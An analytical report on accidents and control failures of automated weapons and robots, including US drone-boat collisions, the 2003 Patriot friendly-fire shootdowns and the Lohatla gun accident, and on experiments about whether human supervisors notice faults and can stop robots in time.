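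The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault was behind the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says a person sent it, but gives no source for this. Reuters, which identified the drone as a BlackSea boat, quoted someone with direct knowledge who blamed both software failures and human error.

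The answer matters for deciding who was at fault, but in either case, disconnecting the engine with a switch on the drone before the tow began would have prevented any remote command from starting it. None of the accounts mentions such a switch or any way for the captain to stop the drone. Even with a way to stop it, the captain would have had very little time to act, because the drone was close behind and accelerating.

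The third failure came in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix its software, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. The second boat appeared to continue on its course. The Maritime Executive concluded from the video that the stalled boat was probably a Corsair and the second boat was probably a GARC.

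The published accounts do not include the GARC's orders or show whether anyone tried to stop it. They suggest that the people in charge were busy with the stalled boat, although the moving one was now the greater danger. At 30 knots, an illustrative speed not measured from the video, a boat travels about 15 metres per second. An operator who took five seconds to see the problem and send a stop command would have needed a gap of about 77 metres, plus the boat's stopping distance.

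A rule could have reduced the risk by making every nearby boat slow down when one stopped unexpectedly, until someone had located the stopped boat. The boats could apply this rule automatically if a stalled boat could still broadcast its position, which would require a transmitter that did not depend on the failed software.

### What the Navy and the companies changed

After the June accident, the people running the training paused work to review what went wrong and began adding safety procedures, which the Navy did not describe. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that, after the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract but said it stood behind the safety of its product.

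The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused either accident. Reuters' source described breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external software, which could be the fault of either company or of whoever connected the two. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters on the accidents. Without a published technical investigation, the owners of similar boats cannot easily check whether theirs have the same problem. Makers of surgical robots, by contrast, must describe the defect when they recall a product.

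The US nevertheless deployed the boats in the conflict with Iran within a year. Jeans (2026), in *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, reports that by late March GARCs had patrolled for more than 450 hours and covered more than 2,200 nautical miles in the Middle East. A source told Jeans that another GARC had become inoperable during a recent test in the region. The Pentagon declined to comment on the test failures.

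The patrols are evidence that the boats can do useful work, but they provide little evidence about the risk of a high-speed collision because the boats averaged only about 5 knots. The Pentagon did not state whether the patrols were free of accidents. Even if they were, 450 hours would rule out only accident rates above about one per 150 hours, by the same rule as for the da Vinci 5.

Drone boats can also save lives. In June 2026, a Saronic boat picked up the crew of a helicopter that had come down at sea, apparently the first such rescue (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). Sending an uncrewed boat meant no other crew had to face the danger.

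The next month, US forces used drone boats as weapons. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran. A few days later, a GARC with an explosive warhead blew a large hole in a decommissioned warship during an exercise, according to *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026). An accidental engine start like the one in Channel Islands Harbor would be far more dangerous on a boat carrying a live warhead.

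### When the control link fails

An operator can lose contact with a vehicle because of distance, terrain, a software error or enemy jamming, which drowns out the radio signal. The vehicle then has to act without instructions. It can stop, return or continue, but none of these is always safe:

| Response | Danger without an enemy | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The vehicle blocks a route or drifts into the path of others | Jam the link, then capture or destroy the vehicle |
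| Return | It hits people or vessels that have moved into its way | Follow it to its base, or mislead it with false position signals |
| Continue | It carries out an order that no longer suits the situation | Jam the link so that nobody can call it back |

The boats in May and July show why stopping by default can be harmful at sea. On land, a robot dog that stopped in a doorway could block the soldiers behind it. A boat that returned with an explosive charge would be heading for its own crew. Continuing may be reasonable for a patrol boat that loses contact for a minute in a known dead spot, but it is much harder to justify for an attack boat if a civilian ship could enter its path.

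An enemy who knows how a vehicle responds to losing its link can trigger that response by jamming the link. Varying the response between missions would make this harder, but would also make the vehicle less predictable for the soldiers and sailors working near it. A reasonable compromise is to choose the response for each stage of a mission before launch and tell only the people who need to keep clear. A boat could shut down its engine in harbour, idle with its lights on in a training area, and return to an agreed meeting point away from its crew when on patrol.

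Stopping or returning after a lost link works only if the vehicle can detect that it has lost contact with its operator. An attacker who used the third Vision 60 flaw would have replaced the operator's messages with others, so the robot would still have had a working link and nothing would have triggered it to stop or return. One remedy is for the operator's controller to send a regular signal with a cryptographic signature that an attacker cannot forge. If valid signals stop arriving, the vehicle treats the link as lost, even if it is still receiving other commands.

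The designer then has to decide how many signals the vehicle may miss before it reacts. Suppose the controller sends *N* signals an hour, each has a probability *p* of getting lost, and the vehicle reacts after *n* losses in a row. If the losses are independent, the number of false alarms per hour is about

*N*(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ

If a vehicle is sent ten signals a second and one in five is lost, reacting after half a second without a signal would cause about nine false alarms an hour. Waiting a full second would cut that to about one in 340 hours. During that second, a Vision 60 could walk 2.5 metres under an attacker's control, and a boat at 30 knots could travel 15 metres. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than calculated here.

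An armed vehicle needs a separate safe state for its weapon. If the link failed, a robot dog could stay where it was and lock its gun, whatever it had been doing. Crews had to tow the boats in May, and a live warhead on a drifting boat would endanger any crew that came to tow it. The warhead should disarm without a command over the link, and the boat should have an indicator showing whether the warhead is armed that the crew can read from a safe distance.

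## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an air defence system that the US Army uses to shoot down missiles and aircraft. A Patriot battery detects and classifies objects in the sky and can fire at them automatically while people supervise, though it doesn't walk or steer itself as a robot dog or a drone boat does. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Parts of the American investigations remain classified, but officials have published much more about these shootings than about the drone-boat accidents.

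### What the computer does and what the crew decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where the crew watch symbols on a display. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The computer classifies each object by how it flies and whether it sends a coded reply to an identification signal, called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). A friendly aircraft with broken equipment sends no reply, just like an enemy missile.

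The crew must then add information the computer lacks, such as which friendly flights are in the area, and apply the rules of engagement, which set out when they may fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for making the final decision. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

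John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the system would fire only in a nuclear war. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army therefore initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

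In the Gulf War of 1991, the Army used Patriots against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to keep controlling each step. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system after the war. According to Hawley, it then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

### The Tornado on 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The symbol on the battery crew's display showed a missile coming directly towards them. They fired, and the Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

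The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

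The Tornado did not respond to the battery's encrypted identification signal, Mode 4. Ground crew had checked the identification equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for returning with broken identification equipment. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery could not check it because the necessary codes had not been loaded.

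The battery may have lacked those codes because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had had this picture.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Patriots had no general air defence role in this war, but the rules allowed a battery to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed reckless.

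The Ministry of Defence does not state which mode the battery was in, but it says the crew launched the missile. Requiring a person's consent to fire might therefore not have saved the Tornado.

### The F/A-18 on 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave people time to check the target again.

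On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy near Karbala, in central Iraq, as he was flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. There are two accounts of how this happened.

In Hawley's account, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the expected position of the false target, the Patriot missile switched on its seeker, which found White's jet instead.

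US Central Command, which ran the war, published a short summary of its investigation 20 months later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the summary, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded it was a target. The command centre then ordered two missiles to be launched.

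The accounts disagree about whether the officer meant to fire, but they may be easier to reconcile on what the radars detected. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. Both batteries may therefore have been following White's jet while their radars together produced the "missile". Hawley's account is more detailed, and his team had read the investigators' documents, but the public evidence is not enough to establish what the officer intended.

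Neither account establishes whether the jet's IFF was working or how long the crews had to decide. If the computer was tracking a missile that did not exist, a working IFF might have made no difference.

Central Command found that the matching reports made everyone more confident. That would have been reasonable if the batteries' errors had been independent. If, for example, each wrongly reported a missile once in 1,000 cases, both would do so by chance only once in a million. But if interference between their radars caused both reports, the second added almost no evidence.

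### Testing the explanations

Investigators and researchers have blamed several parts of the system, and each explanation fits the two shootings differently:

| Possible cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification software | Criteria too broad for the threat from Iraq | Reported a missile where there was none |
| Identification equipment | A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting | Role unclear |
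| Communication links | Crew lacked the wider picture | Links helped to spread the mistake |
| Training | Little practice in spotting false alarms | Officer may not have known, or may have forgotten, what "ready" would do |
| Doctrine | Engage early and trust the system | Launchers on standby, but automatic mode still on |

The case for blaming identification equipment is very strong for the Tornado, but the problem was wider. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

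Better communications would probably have helped the Tornado, but in the F/A-18 case the batteries and command centre were in contact and passed the same false information to each other. They needed information that did not depend on Patriot radars, such as the position of every returning jet.

The software explanation depends partly on how many friendly aircraft were in the sky. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of fighting, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If *F* is the number of friendly flights, *q* is the chance of wrongly engaging one, and *M* is the number of enemy missiles engaged, the share of engagements that are mistakes is

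*Fq* / (*Fq* + *M*)

Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 flights is an error rate of only about 1 in 20,500, but because there were just nine real missiles, 2 of 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. With 900 missiles and the same number of flights, the share would have been about 0.2%. Much the same software could therefore be useful in a heavy missile attack but dangerous in a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

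Ding reports that tests had already shown that Patriots might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the problem remained uncorrected and training did not cover it. According to UPI (2003), White wrote in his last email home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns.

Ding argues that the deeper cause was how the Pentagon bought the software. The Army and the main contractor, Raytheon, settled the design early and didn't test it with soldiers until near the end, when major changes were too expensive. This is a better explanation of why known faults remained than one based only on what crews did in the last minute. It is less convincing for the missing communications equipment, which was a problem of deployment.

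### How far "operator error" survives

Most of this explanation does not apply to the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules. The British inquiry also concluded that the crew had complied with the rules, but it criticised those rules.

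The F/A-18 case is harder to judge. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order, because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

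If Hawley's account of the order is right, the officer made a mistake. But the design turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. Standby was also an improvised safeguard that disappeared as soon as someone wanted the launchers available. A control that required a separate decision to fire would have made the same mistake harmless.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. This is persuasive for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had a minute to decide and no wider picture of the airspace. It is less persuasive for the F/A-18, where an officer who understood the system better might have taken the batteries out of automatic mode before making the launchers ready.

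### Why supervising may take more skill than operating

Hawley argues that automation requires more experienced operators, though armies often expect it to let them use less experienced ones. The computer does the routine work, so operators are left with the cases it handles badly, which are also the hardest for people. To recognise those cases, operators need to understand both the battle and how the computer classifies what it detects.

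Supervisors also get less practice than operators who control every engagement by hand, because those operators keep track of what is happening and use their skills all day. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootings, described the supervisor's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A supervisor may watch for hours without acting, then have to notice a problem, work out its cause and take control.

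Patriot crews were not adequately trained. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the Army's investigators, who criticised "rote drills" and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley also blames automation bias, which earlier research had demonstrated, but warns against blaming operators too much, because the Army had taught them to trust the machine and often put inexperienced people in key positions.

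Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because the person at the controls has no good basis for disagreeing with the computer. He complains that officials have been satisfied with this arrangement despite a requirement for human control similar to the one in the Pentagon's later directive on autonomous weapons.

Hawley says he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, and he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Simulators can help, but it is hard to build exercises around situations nobody has foreseen. His evidence supports better training, but it also suggests that training cannot make up for a system that often needs correcting at short notice.

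### When people are too slow

The case for automation is that a missile may arrive before people can decide what to do. Hawley accepts this for large ballistic missile attacks, which could overwhelm operators who had to approve every step. During such an attack, too little trust in the system may be as dangerous as too much.

The Patriot's record in 2003 gives this argument some support. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. In 1991, by contrast, a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Ding attributes the failure to a software timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. The attack shows how much harm a missed missile can do, but it doesn't support trusting the computer,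 because the automation failed there too.

After White's death, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission. Hawley thinks this restriction effectively took the Patriots out of the war, and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came.

These positions are compatible if the degree of automation depends on the threat. Nine missiles in 30 days were few enough for people to handle, although each one left little time. A battery could require consent while missiles are rare and switch to automatic fire in a mass attack. But the switch would have to be clear to everyone, since confusion about the mode may have killed White.

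### What changed after the shootings

The Defense Science Board called for better identification equipment, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. These changes would have given the Tornado's crew a good chance of learning about the fault in time. In 2004, the Ministry of Defence was implementing the recommendations of both the inquiry and the commander.

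The most direct change to the Patriot was a function called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement but doesn't put the launchers on standby, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This corrects the problem in his account of the F/A-18, because operators can now make a launcher ready without causing it to fire. It would help less in a case like the Tornado's, in which the crew believed the classification and chose to fire.

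The Army also added situations like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not make training substantially longer. Units gained access to extra training equipment. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built around difficult cases, but the Army did little to adopt its teaching method. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

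The evidence on whether these changes worked is limited and not very reassuring. After a test of upgraded software, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester concluded that operating the Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire, which may have prevented accidents even if the crews and software had not improved much.

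A period without friendly aircraft being shot down would show that the error rate had fallen below that of 2003 only if it included about 61,500 friendly flights near active Patriots, by the same rule as for the da Vinci 5. Those flights would also need to take place in conditions similar to those of 2003.

Air defences have made similar mistakes recently. In December 2024 the warship USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea, hitting one, whose crew ejected, and missing the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable and found a pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in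 Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) does not name the weapon, so the incident is not evidence about the Patriot's repairs, but it shows that crowded skies during a missile and drone attack are still dangerous for friendly pilots.

### The South African gun

Some automated weapons can kill without misclassifying a target. On 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, for a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. The twin-barrelled 35 mm guns could run under computer control, but the defence minister said in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007) that they were in manual mode, with their barrels clamped towards ground targets.

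The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung to the left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Lekota estimated that it fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, which would have left nobody time to press a stop button or take cover.

In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, not the software that was suspected at first. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turned the gun and the lever for selecting hand or motor drive. The board found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. It also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

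The physical damage is fairly strong evidence for a mechanical fault, but people still disagree about whether somebody should have prevented the deaths. The board and the police found no negligence. In Engelbrecht (2008), *Software acquitted*, the defence technology specialist Richard Young disputes this. He believed that the gun's end-stops, which limit how far it can turn and cut its power if it goes too far, were not in place. If so, a basic safety measure was missing. The other guns with sheared pins had apparently not swung round in the same way, which suggests that a broken pin alone did not always cause an accident.

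Accounts of the burst also differ. Engelbrecht reports eight shells in two seconds, while Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) describes hundreds of shells and an officer who tried to stop the gun. The lack of a working stop control would matter more in a longer burst. Whichever account is right, a solid end-stop would have protected the soldiers better than a supervisor, because it would have kept the barrels from turning towards them.

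## Experiments on whether people notice a fault and can take over

A solid end-stop works without human help, but most robots still depend on a person to step in when something goes wrong. That person has to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide to act and reach a control that still works. The robot then has to respond safely. Failure at any one of these steps is enough to lose control. The Patriot crews, for example, misdiagnosed what they saw. An operator locked out of a Vision 60 could understand the problem and still be unable to send a command.

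People do not always need to know what caused a problem before they act. A nurse can stop a delivery robot in a corridor without knowing whether it has been hacked or has a faulty sensor. The cause matters more when someone wants to restart the robot, or when stopping it is dangerous, as in surgery.

### Automation bias and loss of situation awareness

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" for accepting a machine's output too readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice from the machine. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. When an automated aid failed to flag problems, the students using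 it missed more of them than students working without an aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong prompts even though their instruments contradicted it.

People who only watch a machine work can also lose situation awareness, which Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. They may see everything on the screen and still lose track of what it means. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris automated the decisions in a driving navigation task. After the automation failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide than people who had been deciding all along.

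*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies in which experts did realistic work found a much weaker effect or none.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work. On a hospital ward, the extra work of checking a robot may include leaving a patient.

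### Following a robot that had already failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots, carried out at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot led 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and sometimes steered it into the wrong room and around in a circle twice, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

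The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had seen it fail. With no refusals among those 13, the rule applied earlier to the da Vinci 5 suggests that at most about 23% of similar people would refuse in the same situation.

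The researchers also ran smaller tests with other volunteers. In some, an experimenter said the robot had broken down. In others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people in the dark-room test did not leave the way they had come in, but only some followed the robot.

This is strong evidence that people may obey a robot even after it has recently made a mistake, but it is less clear that they were foolish to obey. The robot in the main experiment pointed to a real exit, had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and was the only source of advice. Most of the volunteers were students. Nurses who know the building and have practised evacuating it might behave differently, so the result probably applies better to visitors than to such staff.

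In earlier simulations, people did not trust a robot that made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of real danger may make people more willing to hand over responsibility. That is plausible, but the setting also changed from a screen to a building, which could also explain the difference.

A later virtual experiment found much less obedience. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports how many people followed either one robot that led them all the way or several robots that each pointed to the next:

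| What participants had seen | Followed one robot | Followed several robots |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A robot mistake | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | Under 12% | 3% |

The crowd had more influence than the robot's mistake. On a ward, one staff member who backs away from a robot and warns others may therefore protect several people. But patients may also assume that a faulty robot is safe if they see nurses walk past it. Wagner, who also worked on the 2016 experiment, acknowledges that attempts to confirm simulation results with physical robots have had mixed success.

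People may also obey a robot they already suspect. In Wang and colleagues' study, some participants said they would do so when the robot contradicted a person's memory.

### Drone operators and pilots with false positions

In GPS spoofing, an attacker sends false satellite signals to a drone or aircraft so that it calculates the wrong position. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues at Duke University tested whether drone operators could recognise this. In the experiment, 36 people supervised several simulated drones in two missions. A map showed each drone's reported position, which might be false, while a camera showed the ground actually below it. When the system asked for a check, the operator had to decide whether the two matched.

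The operators made 641 checks and were wrong in 15.0% of those based on road patterns, 19.3% of those based on landmarks and 20.4% of those based on terrain. After only a short practice session, they recognised 78% of real attacks and dismissed 84% of false alarms. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, identified two main ways of checking and found no significant difference in accuracy between them.

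These results on diagnosis are encouraging, but they don't show that operators would notice an attack without a warning. Each warning identified the drone to check, and about half of the warnings were real. The camera picture was always genuine, so military operators would probably do worse against an attacker who could also falsify the video.

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots who received no warning. The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft in three situations with false navigation or speed data. They took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. The most experienced group took 42.0 seconds and the least experienced took 52.3.

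All the pilots seemed to think at first that an instrument had failed. They had noticed a problem, but this diagnosis led some of them to follow the wrong procedure, which would have been dangerous in a real aircraft. Experienced pilots were more likely to radio for help when unsure, which may be the best response for someone who cannot tell a fault from an attack.

Other instruments still showed correct information, but the pilots spent about 71% of their viewing time on the main flight data, some of which was false. The simulator had no air traffic controller to point out the error, and the researchers left out back-up navigation systems, so pilots in a real airliner would probably do better. The experiment may be closer to the situation of a lone operator who sees a robot only on a screen.

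### Watching and interrupting robots

Bystanders who haven't been told to supervise a robot can be slow to react to its errors. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a robot arm making coffee in a university hallway for about three weeks. The 49 participants saw 43 errors, such as the robot forgetting to put a cup under the machine. People reacted visibly to nearly all of them, but on average their first reaction came 18.8 seconds after they could have recognised the error. They spoke to their companions during 51% of the errors and to the robot during only 14%. A missing cup is not urgent, so people would presumably react faster to an arm swinging towards them. But a hospital visitor might also mention a robot's odd behaviour to a relative without telling a nurse.

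People who are waiting for an error do better. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to tell a robot which object to move and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. When it went for the wrong object, they stopped it 5.5 seconds after it began the action, or 4.7 seconds when its screen eyes also showed an image of what it was looking at. The 18.8 seconds was measured from a different starting point, so the difference does not show how much paying attention helps. The robot also had to put down whatever it was holding before it halted. That makes sense if it is holding a ketchup bottle, but could cause serious harm if the object itself were the problem.

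Experienced operators can be slower to intervene than novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could help it once per mission by setting a new point for it to drive to. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck in an empty tunnel, but dangerous when it is moving towards a patient. Only five participants were experienced, so the study gives just a rough idea of how experts behave.

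Kahn and colleagues gave 236 army officer cadets at West Point 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

This may mean that military education reduces automation bias, but the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement. The researchers also surveyed the public three years before the cadets. The study supports teaching soldiers to do a task well before giving them a machine to help, but it does not show how they would react to a robot moving the wrong way.

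The biggest gap in this research concerns nurses and carers. No published experiment appears to have tested whether ward staff notice a hijacked or faulty robot and stop it in time. *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* ran scripted tasks in a realistic mock ward, but it measured whether nurses accepted the robot. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found no evaluation of how organisations respond after an AI error. It adds that asking nurses to rate a system's output afterwards does not show whether they could have interrupted the system at the time.

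A hospital could fill part of this gap by making a robot malfunction in a mock ward without telling staff when to expect it. The hospital should measure both when someone presses the stop button and where the robot comes to rest. *CALM* (2026) had people stop an approaching robot and recorded the remaining distance after it had fully stopped.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

The distance a robot travels after something goes wrong is

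*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the total delay before it starts to brake and *a* is its braking rate. The delay includes noticing, deciding, reaching the control and getting the command to the brakes. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 0.9 metres per second, the total delay is 3 seconds and it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. These are illustrative values. It would travel 2.7 metres before braking and another 0.4 metres while slowing down, or about 3.1 metres in all.

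Changing one value at a time shows what would help most:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 m |
| Brakes twice as strong | 2.9 m |
| Delay cut to 1.5 seconds | 1.8 m |
| Speed cut to 0.45 m/s | 1.5 m |
| Automatic halt after 0.3 seconds | 0.7 m |

Better brakes make little difference because the robot covers most of the distance before a person responds. If the response took 18.8 seconds, as it did with the coffee robot, the robot would travel about 17 metres, enough to pass several patient rooms. Limiting the robot's speed near patients is a good precaution because it works even if nobody is watching, as long as an intruder cannot change the limit.

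### Why staff learn to ignore alarms

An alarm could shorten the delay, but when attacks are rare, most alarms are false, as with the plan checker for humanoids. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker interferes with 1 robot session in 10,000, and that an alarm catches 95% of attacks but also goes off in 1% of normal sessions. Over 10,000 sessions, staff would get roughly 100 false alarms and probably one real one, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

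A hospital with 27 sessions a day would have about two false alarms a week and one attack a year. For each false alarm, a nurse would interrupt other work to check a robot that was behaving normally. A nurse who ignored every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time and would have more time for patients. Most nurses might never see a real attack, so they would not learn from experience that ignoring alarms was dangerous. *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* warns that robots which ask for help too often can cause this kind of alarm fatigue.

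The Duke operators received far fewer false alarms, so their success rate is weak evidence of how they would respond after a year of frequent ones.

Using one alarm for attacks and malfunctions could help. If 1 session in 100 had a malfunction that staff needed to handle, and the alarm caught 95% of those too, about half of all alarms would be real. Staff could respond to both the same way at first, and a technician could work out the cause before anyone restarted the robot.

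### Independent displays

An independent display shows what a robot is doing without relying on information that an intruder could change. A ceiling camera on a separate network could do this in a hospital corridor. The Duke experiment is good evidence that people can use such a display when something prompts them to look. The student pilots' behavior suggests that people may otherwise neglect the display, even when it is in front of them.

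Elfar and colleagues designed a system that advises a drone's operator when to check its position, choosing moments when the landscape makes errors easier to spot. It also limits the number of checks to keep the workload manageable. A hospital using a similar system would have to pay for extra cameras and someone's time, and a camera in a resident's bedroom would create a new privacy risk.

### Stop controls outside the network

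A stop control is not much use if it depends on the system that has failed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) analyses what could go wrong with a robot that would help position patients for breast scans. Speech software could miss a patient's request to stop, or an overloaded touchscreen could pass it on too late. The paper recommends at least one safety-rated stop control that does not depend on the user interface. It does not test how often people would reach the control in time.

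*Athena* (2026) describes a test of a separate radio stop for a tracked rescue robot. The stop worked reliably when the team switched it 1,000 times in each of five conditions, including through a building wall. It cuts the power if the robot receives no message for 300 milliseconds, so jamming the radio would stop the robot. The team timed how quickly the power came back on, which only indirectly measures how quickly the stop would cut it.

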